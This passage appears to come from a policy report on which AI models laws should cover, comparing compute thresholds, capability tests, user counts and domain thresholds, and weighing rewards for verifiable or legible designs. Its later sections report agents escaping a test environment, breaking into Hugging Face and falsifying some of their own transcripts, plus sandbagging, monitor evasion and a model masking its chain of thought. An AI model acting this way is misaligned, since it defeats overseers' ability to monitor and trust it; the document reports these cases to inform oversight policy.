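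The biosecurity organisation SecureBio also gave a reason to single out biology. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, it argued that biological design tools could raise the "ceiling" of harm by helping skilled people create agents more dangerous than natural ones. On this view, a tool that only experts can use may still deserve scrutiny.

In early 2024, Epoch AI found that only xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold, although more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of it. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research had built the model, so an American reporting rule could hardly have applied to them. ESM3 exceeded the threshold by a factor of more than ten in June 2024, while the order was still in force. Evo 2 and EDEN exceed it too.

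AlphaFold, trained with about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, would have fallen well below the order's threshold. The leading protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, so the order tended to favour developers who built knowledge of biology into their models over those who relied on larger training runs.

The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP on about 10 trillion tokens could have all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences in its training data without that data being primarily biological. At ESM3's average of roughly 245 tokens per protein, the sequences would total 1.7 trillion tokens, or 17% of the training data. The developer would use about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP on proteins, more than was used to train ESM3, and would not have to report the model.

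The biological threshold lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The three state laws that copied the order's general threshold left out the biological one and cover only broad foundation models. ESM3 would need nearly 100 times as much compute to reach their threshold, and even then it would probably be too specialised to be covered.

### Whether narrow models are safer

Small, specialised models are arguably usually safer than large ones, although Governor Newsom warned in his veto of SB 1047 that they could be as dangerous. ESM3, for example, designs proteins and makes predictions about them. It can't plan an attack, deceive a supplier or operate a computer, and its user needs to know what to ask for and how to make the result. Developers can also remove dangerous biology more easily from a specialised training set than from a large share of the web.

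If so, rules on use may work better than rules on models. A government could require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and the sequences those customers request. This rule would apply whichever tool produced the design. Universities, which produce most of the biological models that Epoch AI found, would also avoid duties written for large technology companies.

But a specialised model can be combined with a language model. In June 2026, Basecamp Research connected EDEN to Anthropic's Claude, so that a researcher can describe a vaccine problem in plain language and have Claude run the analysis. Anthropic can watch for misuse of Claude, but nobody would be watching someone who connected a downloadable biological model to a downloadable language model. Checks on DNA orders that look for similarity to known dangerous sequences could also miss a design as far from its natural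 relatives as ESM3's fluorescent protein.

A controlled trial could help settle the disagreement. Researchers could ask biologists to do something harmless that resembles a step in an attack, such as redesigning a phage to infect a new strain of bacteria. One group would have ordinary software and a language model, and the other would have a biological model as well. If the second group did not do much better, there would be little reason to put duties on biological models. If it did, researchers could repeat the trial with models of different sizes to see whether the benefit rises with training compute, as it must for a low compute threshold to make sense. To test the alternative of screening DNA orders, researchers could send DNA companies harmless imitations of dangerous designs and count how many the companies caught.

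### Hardware that doesn't count in FLOP

Training-compute thresholds rely on counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. This method is a poor fit for neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain. Their artificial neurons send each other brief pulses called spikes, and a part of the chip does work only when a spike reaches it, whereas an ordinary chip running a dense model uses every parameter at every step.

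Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to such systems. If a spiking network has 100 billion connections, 2% of them receive a spike at each step, and each spike causes one addition, the network performs 2 × 10^9 operations per step. A dense network of the same size would do a multiplication and an addition for every connection, or 2 × 10^11 operations. The developer of the spiking network could therefore report 3 × 10^23 operations for a training run that would count as 3 × 10^25 on ordinary hardware, and neither number would measure the system's capability.

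Some chips make even the lower number hard to define. BrainScaleS, a research system, does part of its computing with analogue circuits, which combine electrical signals with no separate step to count as an addition. Optical chips raise a similar problem because they can multiply by passing light through a material, although a regulator could count the equivalent multiplications. Quantum computers have no agreed conversion into FLOP.

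Neuromorphic systems can also keep learning after their owners start using them, with their connections changing as new data arrive. The EU counts computation done before deployment, so a system could be far below the threshold when it goes on sale and then keep learning for years.

IBM's NorthPole chip, one of Kashif and colleagues' examples, is less of a problem for thresholds than they suggest. It ran a language model with 3 billion parameters quickly and with little energy, but the model had a conventional design, and the test measured the efficiency of running it, not training it. Kashif and colleagues also define FLOP as a speed, whereas the laws count the total operations in a training run, which a more efficient chip doesn't by itself reduce.

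Some researchers favour broader measurements such as NeuroBench, a set of tests that reports accuracy, delay and energy use on different kinds of hardware. This makes chips easier to compare, since laboratories previously used units as different as spikes per neuron and joules per answer. But NeuroBench would make a poor legal threshold. Energy use has the same weakness as FLOP, because a better design needs less of it for the same ability, and tasks such as recognising handwritten digits don't measure dangerous capabilities.

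The problem is still mostly theoretical, since developers train the leading models on conventional chips. If somebody built a dangerous general-purpose model on neuromorphic hardware, the European Commission could designate it based on its capabilities, without an exact FLOP count. Officials in California, New York or Illinois would first have to persuade a court that a spike counts as an "integer or floating-point operation".

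## Other ways to decide which models are covered

Lawmakers could keep using training compute but change the threshold. They could also select models by what they can do, how many people use them, who develops them, which field they are used in, or how much compute they use when they run.

Three models from earlier examples show how each trigger would work. Model B took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses inference scaling, writing much longer answers to match Model A, which took 2 × 10^25. The distilled student with 60 billion parameters has an official total of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP but performs like an ordinary model trained with at least 1.35 × 10^25. The largest version of the protein model ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. Of these four models, the EU presumes systemic risk only for Model A.

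### How many models are above the thresholds

About 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The total has almost certainly risen since, but a precise figure for 2026 is hard to give because most developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, within a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. It estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the larger Claude Opus 4 but calls that figure speculative.

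Forecasts are even less certain. In 2025, Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. For 2028, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above 10^26, with a 90% range of 45 to 148.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment levels off and 528 if it booms. These projections cover only publicly known models that are notable for something such as cost or performance. They also count a base model and its later versions as one model, as with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it.

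### Whether to lower the number or raise it

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold. The American think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler assume, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 5 and better methods for the remaining factor of 200. An ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP five years later. To keep covering models with that ability, the EU would have to set its upper threshold below the 10^23 FLOP it now uses for ordinary general-purpose models.

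Limited regulatory capacity is a reason to raise the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as with more than 10^25. If a thorough assessment took one person a year, assessing all the models above 10^23 within a year would have required more than 300 people, most of them working on models well behind the frontier.

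The two arguments assume different purposes for the threshold. A regulator has to lower it as methods improve to keep covering every model with a certain dangerous ability, but raise it as training runs grow if the aim is to examine the newest abilities when they first appear. Erben and colleagues prefer the second purpose and would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risk. When an ability spreads to smaller models, they would rely on other rules first and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

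A threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover more models than intended. Epoch AI's median projection is that about 30 models will exceed it by the start of 2027. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold would have to rise tenfold every 17 to 20 months to keep pace with them.

Raising the threshold requires no new measurements, and a developer would still know shortly before training whether its model would be covered. But the higher threshold would not cover any of the three test models, and it would no longer cover Model A. The bias would also reappear at a higher level of ability. A student trained with 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the compute of the test student, would perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, but only the ordinary model would be above the threshold.

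### The European debate

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, support revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption. The AI Act already lets a provider contest the presumption, so a new mechanism would matter mainly if it were easier to use.

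The European Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though experts and governments had urged one. He also reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

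The version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026 still sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, so no delegated act had changed the threshold by that date. Until one does, providers of models just above the threshold have to contest the presumption one model at a time.

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would match the thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, which would simplify planning for companies that sell in all of them. But providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to notify the Commission, so officials would have to find any dangerous models in that range themselves, as they already must for models below 10^25.

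### A number tied to the largest training run

A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training runs grow. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028 under such a rule. The number would stay steady, whereas a fixed threshold would cover more new models each year.

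The regulator has to know how much compute the largest training run used. Public estimates are too rough for this. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been the largest model, Epoch AI's range would have put the threshold between 1.1 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Notifications to the Commission give better figures, but only for models that developers intend to sell in the EU.

Erben and colleagues warn that companies would find it harder to plan and that a leading laboratory could time its disclosures to move the threshold. If the largest known run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a company announced one of 10^27, the threshold would jump from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26, and the rules would no longer cover any model in between. Using the average trend among leading developers would make the threshold harder to manipulate. Regulators could also publish the range they expect for the next year or so, since a training run usually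 takes two to six months.

They tentatively prefer a permanent expert body that keeps the threshold under review, although their summary suggests formal reviews twice a year. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold set for six months has to allow for a doubling.

None of these arrangements would cover the three test models, which would fall further below the threshold every year. A relative threshold also favours developers who use much less compute than the largest training run and rely on better methods. If leading developers moved their budgets from training to inference, the largest run might stop growing, and the threshold would then stay the same while the best systems kept improving.

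### Capability tests

The AI Act defines systemic-risk models by their capabilities, so testing those capabilities would fit the law's purpose more closely than counting compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures and compute as an initial filter.

The simplest version would cover any model that reaches a set score on a benchmark, such as the score an ordinary pre-trained model reaches at 10^25 FLOP. The distilled student would be covered because the test doesn't depend on how a model acquired its ability. Model B would be covered too, provided the testers let it write long enough answers. ESM3 would score nothing on a general test because it can't process the questions, so the regulator would need a separate test for protein design. A general test can therefore cover models that rely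 on distillation or inference scaling, but it would still miss specialised ones.

Erben and colleagues point out that scores depend on how testers phrase the questions, and that a low score doesn't prove a model lacks an ability. A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit a different model from the one it releases. Erben and colleagues suggest combining the results of many benchmarks into one score. They mention principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination that best captures how models differ. A combined score makes it harder for a developer to hide one skill, but it can also obscure exceptional hacking ability in a model that is average overall.

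Testing also comes too late to trigger precautions during the training run. A fixed passing score becomes outdated too, because ordinary models soon reach scores that only leading models used to reach.

The cost depends heavily on the token limit. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a test of 100 tasks with one attempt of 1 million tokens each would cost $500. Ten attempts at each task, with 10 million tokens per attempt, would cost $50,000, not including pay for the staff who design the tasks and check the results. The $500 test could miss Model B, since agents needed limits of 10 million tokens or more for some of AISI's cyber tasks.

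A regulator could go further and estimate risk directly. Under a risk threshold, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than a set amount. Other industries use such limits. American aviation rules require the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal test in theory, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They would use risk limits to help choose the capability levels that trigger safety measures.

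### Number of users

A widely used model can cause harm without being especially capable. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission also considers the number of registered end users when deciding whether to designate a model, but neither factor automatically puts a model in the strictest class.

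In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the JRC, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this by counting the people who interact directly with a model. Someone who asks a chatbot a question would count, but someone who only reads an article it wrote would not, since otherwise nearly every internet user would count. Each month, large services would report how many users had sent more than a minimum number of requests to each model. The regulator would then add up each model's figures from every company that offers it.

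Most services already have these figures, so reporting them would take little work. The main difficulty is that developers often build products on somebody else's model. If a travel company with a million customers uses a model through OpenAI's programming interface, OpenAI sees one customer. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the travel company report its users as well, although this would count a few people twice. They reject downloads as a substitute because downloads don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because most people don't know which version they are using.

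Their main concern is bias. A slight political slant could shift public opinion if millions of people consulted the same model every day. They say reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", though they think its milder harms are almost certainly happening already. The laws' compute thresholds mostly target severe harms, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which a single user may be able to cause. A threshold based on the number of users would add protection against a different danger, but it could not replace one based on capability.

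A trigger based on the number of users would cover the distilled student if it became popular, which is quite likely because small models need little compute to run. Model B uses six times as much compute per answer as Model A, so fewer companies would offer it to a mass market. ESM3 is useful mainly to biologists and would probably never reach the threshold. An attacker who runs Model B privately counts as one user at most. The trigger is therefore less likely to cover models that need a lot of compute to run or that serve specialists, and regulators would learn whether a model is covered only after its release.

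### Revenue and research spending

Regulators could instead choose which companies to cover and apply the duties to every model those companies build. Unlike the revenue conditions in the American state laws, this approach wouldn't require a company to have a model above the compute threshold.

Revenue is easy to check from annual company accounts, but it is a poor measure of a company's AI work. A supermarket chain that trains a small model to answer customers' questions could have more revenue than a leading laboratory, while a new company with billions from investors could have almost none.

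Spending on AI research and development would be a better guide because it includes work that the official compute total leaves out. In an earlier example, a company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments and only 8 × 10^24 on the final training run. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, it spent about $19.6 million on computation, but only $5.6 million of that was for the run that counts. Its spending would also include the cost of training a teacher or a reward model. But accountants would have to decide which salaries and shared computers belong to AI research, and companies would have a reason to classify them as something else.

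Under such a rule, a large company couldn't avoid coverage by building Model B or the student instead of Model A. But the rule would still favour methods that small developers can afford. A start-up with little revenue and a small research budget could distil the student for about $6 million in computation and be exempt. The company or university behind a biological model would usually be exempt too. Without a further test, the rule would also cover every harmless model a large company makes, from spelling checkers to weather-forecasting models.

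A threshold based on the cost of a single training run doesn't solve these problems, because it mostly measures the same thing as a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues add that there is no standard rule for whether that cost includes salaries and failed experiments. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, the computation for Model B cost $1.4 million and for ESM3 about $750,000, so a $7 million threshold would cover neither.

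### Thresholds by domain

A law can set a lower compute threshold for models in a dangerous field. The revoked US executive order did this for biology, setting the threshold at 10^23 operations. Among the triggers that use information available before training, only this kind of threshold would cover ESM3.

But such a threshold doesn't cover Model B or the student, which are general models. It also leaves out a general model that learns a lot of biology along with everything else. A law could cover that kind of model by counting only the compute a model uses on biological data, even if it also learns other things. The general model in the earlier example, which used 1.7 × 10^24 of its 10^25 FLOP on protein sequences, would then be well above 10^23.

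Under that version, the same model would reach 10^23 if just 1% of its data were biological sequences. It is uncertain whether so small a share gives a general model any useful skill in biology. Developers would also have to keep exact records of what each batch of training data contained. A higher threshold, perhaps 10^24, would avoid some false alarms but miss most biological models.

Setting a threshold is even harder for other fields. Hacking, for example, draws on general programming, so it may not be possible to tell from a model's training data how good it is at attacking computers. Domain thresholds are most useful where the relevant data are easy to recognise. Even there, the burden would fall largely on universities, and a model like AlphaFold could stay below the threshold.

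### Inference compute

*Beyond Training* surveys the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the British government's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them attaches duties to inference. Erben and colleagues think a threshold aimed at developers is not meant to cover inference, because customers often decide how much of it to use.

A law could count all the compute a model uses to answer users. The company that runs the model can measure this, but the total mainly reflects how popular the model is. If 100 million people each ask Model A ten questions a day, it uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reaches 10^25 FLOP after 50 days. An attacker who uses Model B for 1,000 long attempts to attack a computer network needs only 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

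Counting compute per customer would track the danger more closely. But 6 × 10^20 FLOP is also enough for 3 million ordinary answers from Model A, so a threshold low enough to cover the attacker would also cover a busy customer-service department. The attacker could also avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several accounts or running a downloaded model on rented chips.

Cloud companies could in principle identify such customers, as some researchers have proposed for training. *Beyond Training* notes that this is harder for inference because inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often sent by other programs, and because monitoring individual requests intrudes more on users' privacy. A scheme that relied on large cloud companies would also miss widely available downloadable models.

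Another approach would combine training and inference compute in one number. By Ord's rule of thumb, Model B would match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP if it used ten times its normal inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks implies 5 to 25 times. A law would also have to define normal inference, and a different definition could move the same model across the threshold. *Beyond Training* describes Watson's broader proposal for a weighted score that also includes agent scaffolding and unusual hardware, but changing any of the weights could also move a model across the threshold.

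A threshold based on inference compute would favour distilled models, because they can give good answers with little compute. ESM3 would probably also fall below the threshold, since it has few users.

### The triggers compared

The table is based on three assumptions: the capability test covers general skills, the relative threshold is a tenth of the compute used in a training run larger than 10^26 FLOP, and the domain threshold for biological models is 10^23 FLOP.

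| Trigger | When the answer is known | Cost of applying it | Covers Model B? | Covers the student? | Covers ESM3? | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Before training | Low | No | No | No | Inference scaling, distillation, specialised models |
| 10^26 FLOP | Before training | Low | No | No | No | The same, at a higher level of ability |
| A tenth of the largest run | Before training, but the number moves | Low if the largest run is known | No | No | No | The same, and developers well behind the largest run |
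| Capability tests | After training | High | Yes, with enough tokens | Yes | No | Specialised models |
| Number of users | After release, monthly | Low for large services | Only if popular | Only if popular | Unlikely | Specialised models and models that are expensive to run |
| Revenue or research spending | Yearly | Low for revenue, moderate for research | Only from a large company | Only from a large company | Unlikely | Methods that small developers can afford |
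| Lower number for biology | Before training | Low for regulators, higher for universities | No | No | Yes | General models, and biological models with built-in knowledge |
| Total inference compute | After release | Moderate | Only if popular | Only if popular | Unlikely | Distillation and models with few users |

### Combining triggers

Joining two triggers with "and" makes a law narrower, because a model must meet both. California's revenue condition spares small companies, but it can't bring in a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses. A law that joins triggers with "or" can cover such a model, because the model needs to meet only one of them.

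The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold already works as an "or" rule, but officials have no regular way to find such models. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, mainly to catch developers who underreport it. The same check would find Model B and the distilled student even if their developers had reported their compute correctly.

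A regulator could do this in two stages, first running the $500 test on all general models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI counted 324 models above that threshold in 2025, including some that aren't general, so this stage would cost at most about $160,000 in tokens. The regulator would then run the $50,000 test on the 30 most promising models, for another $1.5 million. To avoid missing models like B, the first stage should use at least two token limits, and any model whose score is still rising quickly at the higher limit should go on to the second stage. Biological models would need their own test.

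The token bill is small compared with the cost of training a single leading model, and the regulator could pay it instead of asking small developers to. Staff would cost more. The regulator would also need access to models before release, or it would learn about some of them only afterwards.

Such a system would make a higher compute threshold easier to defend. The threshold could rise to 10^26 and give early notice of the largest runs, while regulators used tests to find equally capable models below it. The AI Act lets the Commission update both the compute threshold and the benchmarks for judging capability, so it could make both changes without a new law. Raising the threshold alone would reduce the workload but leave the status of the test models unchanged. Officials in the three American states would need their legislatures to add the second trigger.

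## Whether rules could reward verifiable or legible designs

Lawmakers can use training compute, test scores, user numbers or revenue to decide which models a law covers, but none of these gives developers a reason to build models that outsiders can check. Lawmakers could provide that reason by reducing the duties for designs that let people prove how a model will behave or read its reasoning. This would work only if regulators could measure those properties and the measurements stayed reliable once companies could save money by meeting the standard.

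### What the two properties mean

A verifiable design lets an outsider prove or check some claim about a system's behaviour. A legible design lets people read, at least in part, how a system reaches its outputs. A system can have one property without the other. A small neural network that steers a drone might come with a proof that the drone never flies above 100 metres, although nobody can read why it turns when it does. Conversely, people may easily follow a chatbot that writes out its reasoning but be unable to prove anything about its next answer.

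Openness doesn't make a model legible. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, but they can't tell from its 405 billion parameters why it gave a particular answer. Explaining a decision to users doesn't make a system legible either. A bank's system may tell an applicant that it refused a loan because of low income, but this explanation, though useful, may not describe the calculation behind the refusal. Good test results aren't verification, because 10,000 successful tests show only what a model did in those tests, while a proof covers every case included in the claim.

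### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for verifiable AI. The plan, called "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

In an AI-controlled insulin pump, for example, the world model is a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The safety specification is a precise rule, such as keeping the daily chance of dangerously low blood sugar below one in a million. The verifier checks a proof that the controller follows this rule in every situation the equations allow.

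The guarantee depends on the equations and the rule being right. If the equations leave out an illness that changes how patients respond to insulin, the pump can harm a patient even though the proof is correct. For a chatbot, the world model would have to describe what people do with the chatbot's answers, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a rule like "does not help anyone build a weapon".

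However, a regulator may need a proof only about what a model produces, rather than about the whole model. A large, unverified model could write a control program together with a proof that the program is safe, and a small, trusted checker could reject any program whose proof fails. This would suit tasks with exact rules, such as running part of a power grid, much better than open conversation.

### What people have proved so far

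seL4, the core of an operating system, is a well-known success in verifying ordinary software. In 2009 its developers finished proving that about 8,700 lines of code meet their specification, after roughly 20 person-years of work.

Neural networks are harder to verify. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes proofs about networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons. One claim was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. A proof program can rule out many of them at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the network's size.

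Levy and Perl put the practical limit for such exact proofs at a few thousand neurons. Researchers have proved narrower claims about image classifiers with millions of parameters, for example that no tiny change to a particular picture will change its label. These proofs are far from a guarantee about everything a language model with 100 billion parameters might write.

Levy and Perl therefore propose statistical certificates. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. A tester would then give the system many slightly altered inputs and estimate how often it fails. On the small aviation networks, the estimates differed from the exact results by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

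Very low failure rates are hard to establish by testing alone. If a system fails each trial with probability δ, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − δ)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below δ, a tester needs about 3/δ trials without a failure. A rate of one in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 trials, while one in a billion, the hourly limit for critical aircraft functions, requires about 3 billion.

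Levy and Perl's method needs fewer trials because it assumes that the network's confidence scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't always hold. Their certificate also covers only accidental failures, not those an attacker provokes, so it provides little assurance against misuse. They cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in formatting.

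For now, a reward for verifiable designs would go mainly to developers of small controllers and classifiers, which fall below the compute thresholds. Legibility is a more realistic basis for rewarding developers of large language models above the thresholds.

### Reading a chain of thought

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. It solves harder problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much as a person does with a long sum (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The resulting text is its chain of thought. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, can read this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a programming task. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from the evidence the monitor sees.

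*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as a new opportunity for AI safety. Its many co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AISI. They say that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that monitorability may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

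A model's written reasoning is most useful as evidence of how it reached an answer when it couldn't have solved the task without writing that reasoning. On an easy task, the model may not need the text, so the text may leave out what determined the answer.

Developers can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor by training the model to produce reasoning that looks good, by training only its final answers in ways that also change its reasoning, or by adopting a design that does more reasoning without writing it down. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the think tank IAPS, focuses on designs with no written reasoning. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the report's co-authors considers such designs the most worrying route.

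A looped transformer hides some of its reasoning by passing its internal numbers through the same group of layers several times before producing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones in studies with 50% to 90% less computing power. That gives developers a strong reason to use them, even though nobody can read the intermediate steps.

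A July 2026 incident made the value of readable reasoning much clearer. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI reported that its current monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

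The records weren't fully reliable. Henry adds that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts and had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts one investigating group evaluated. The alterations were small, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

### How to measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for this. In one type, the testers make a change, for example adding a hint to a question, and see whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. In another, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In the third, it has to detect a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

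The tests combine two rates into one score:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. Suppose a model cheats on 500 tasks and behaves honestly on another 500. If the monitor flags 400 of the cheating cases and clears 450 of the honest ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it never clears an honest one.

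A separate measure, controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as to avoid a certain word. Low controllability is reassuring because it suggests that the model couldn't easily disguise its reasoning from a monitor.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: whether a model's reasoning reads as natural language, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, how often a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitor. None of the three large developers the paper examined disclosed all four. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls for developers to publish monitorability results.

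### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that often omitted the evidence a monitor needed. Most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

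It remained in a few tests. On one set of health questions, for example, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. A monitor reading that explanation could easily miss the opinion's influence.

Controllability rose sharply. When its chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, the testers told Astra not to reason about a question. It filled its chain of thought with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

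Earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a controllability score of only 0.3% for GPT-5.4. The testers measured it on much longer text, so it isn't directly comparable with Astra's. But the study behind that score also found that reinforcement learning greatly reduced controllability, whereas OpenAI found that Astra's increased during such training.

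OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text. In one sabotage test, a specialised monitor that could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's working monitor was less reliable and sometimes failed to issue its most urgent alert.

OpenAI is fairly confident that changes to the architecture didn't cause the increase in controllability, but it is still looking for the cause. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company would share more about the architecture later. Until it does, outsiders can't properly check whether the architecture changes were the cause.

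### Footholds in existing law

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some recruitment software, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The EU's 2026 revision postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 13 sets a minimum for every high-risk system and doesn't reward developers who exceed it. It also concerns explanations for users more than access to a model's internal reasoning.

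According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must give independent evaluators free access to their models and chains of thought. The code's examples of safeguards also include quantitative guarantees about behaviour and methods for making chains of thought transparent.

The code reduces some duties when a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already had a full risk assessment. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, and the company must know of no difference in architecture or behaviour likely to increase the risk. A company that switches to unreadable reasoning could therefore lose this relief, but readable reasoning alone isn't enough to qualify.

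Legibility is also unlikely to help a provider contest the presumption of systemic risk, because that challenge depends on the model's capabilities. The Commission can amend the compute threshold, but the Act gives it that power to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, so a higher threshold for legible models would probably require changing the Act itself.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a more general reward. The state's attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI systems, and developers of certified systems would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill didn't require readable reasoning, though a certifying organisation could have, and it didn't pass in 2025.

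State laws on frontier models do less to reward legible designs. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that they require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence developers must keep. A developer could therefore build a highly legible model and still delete the reasoning that investigators would need.

### Ways to reward a design

A safe harbour protects a company from certain lawsuits or penalties if the company meets set conditions. SB 813 is one example, and in 2025 Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, similarly proposed giving certified companies legal protection. Neither proposal specifically rewarded legible models. If the certifier did its job badly, a safe harbour could leave the victims of a dangerous model without compensation.

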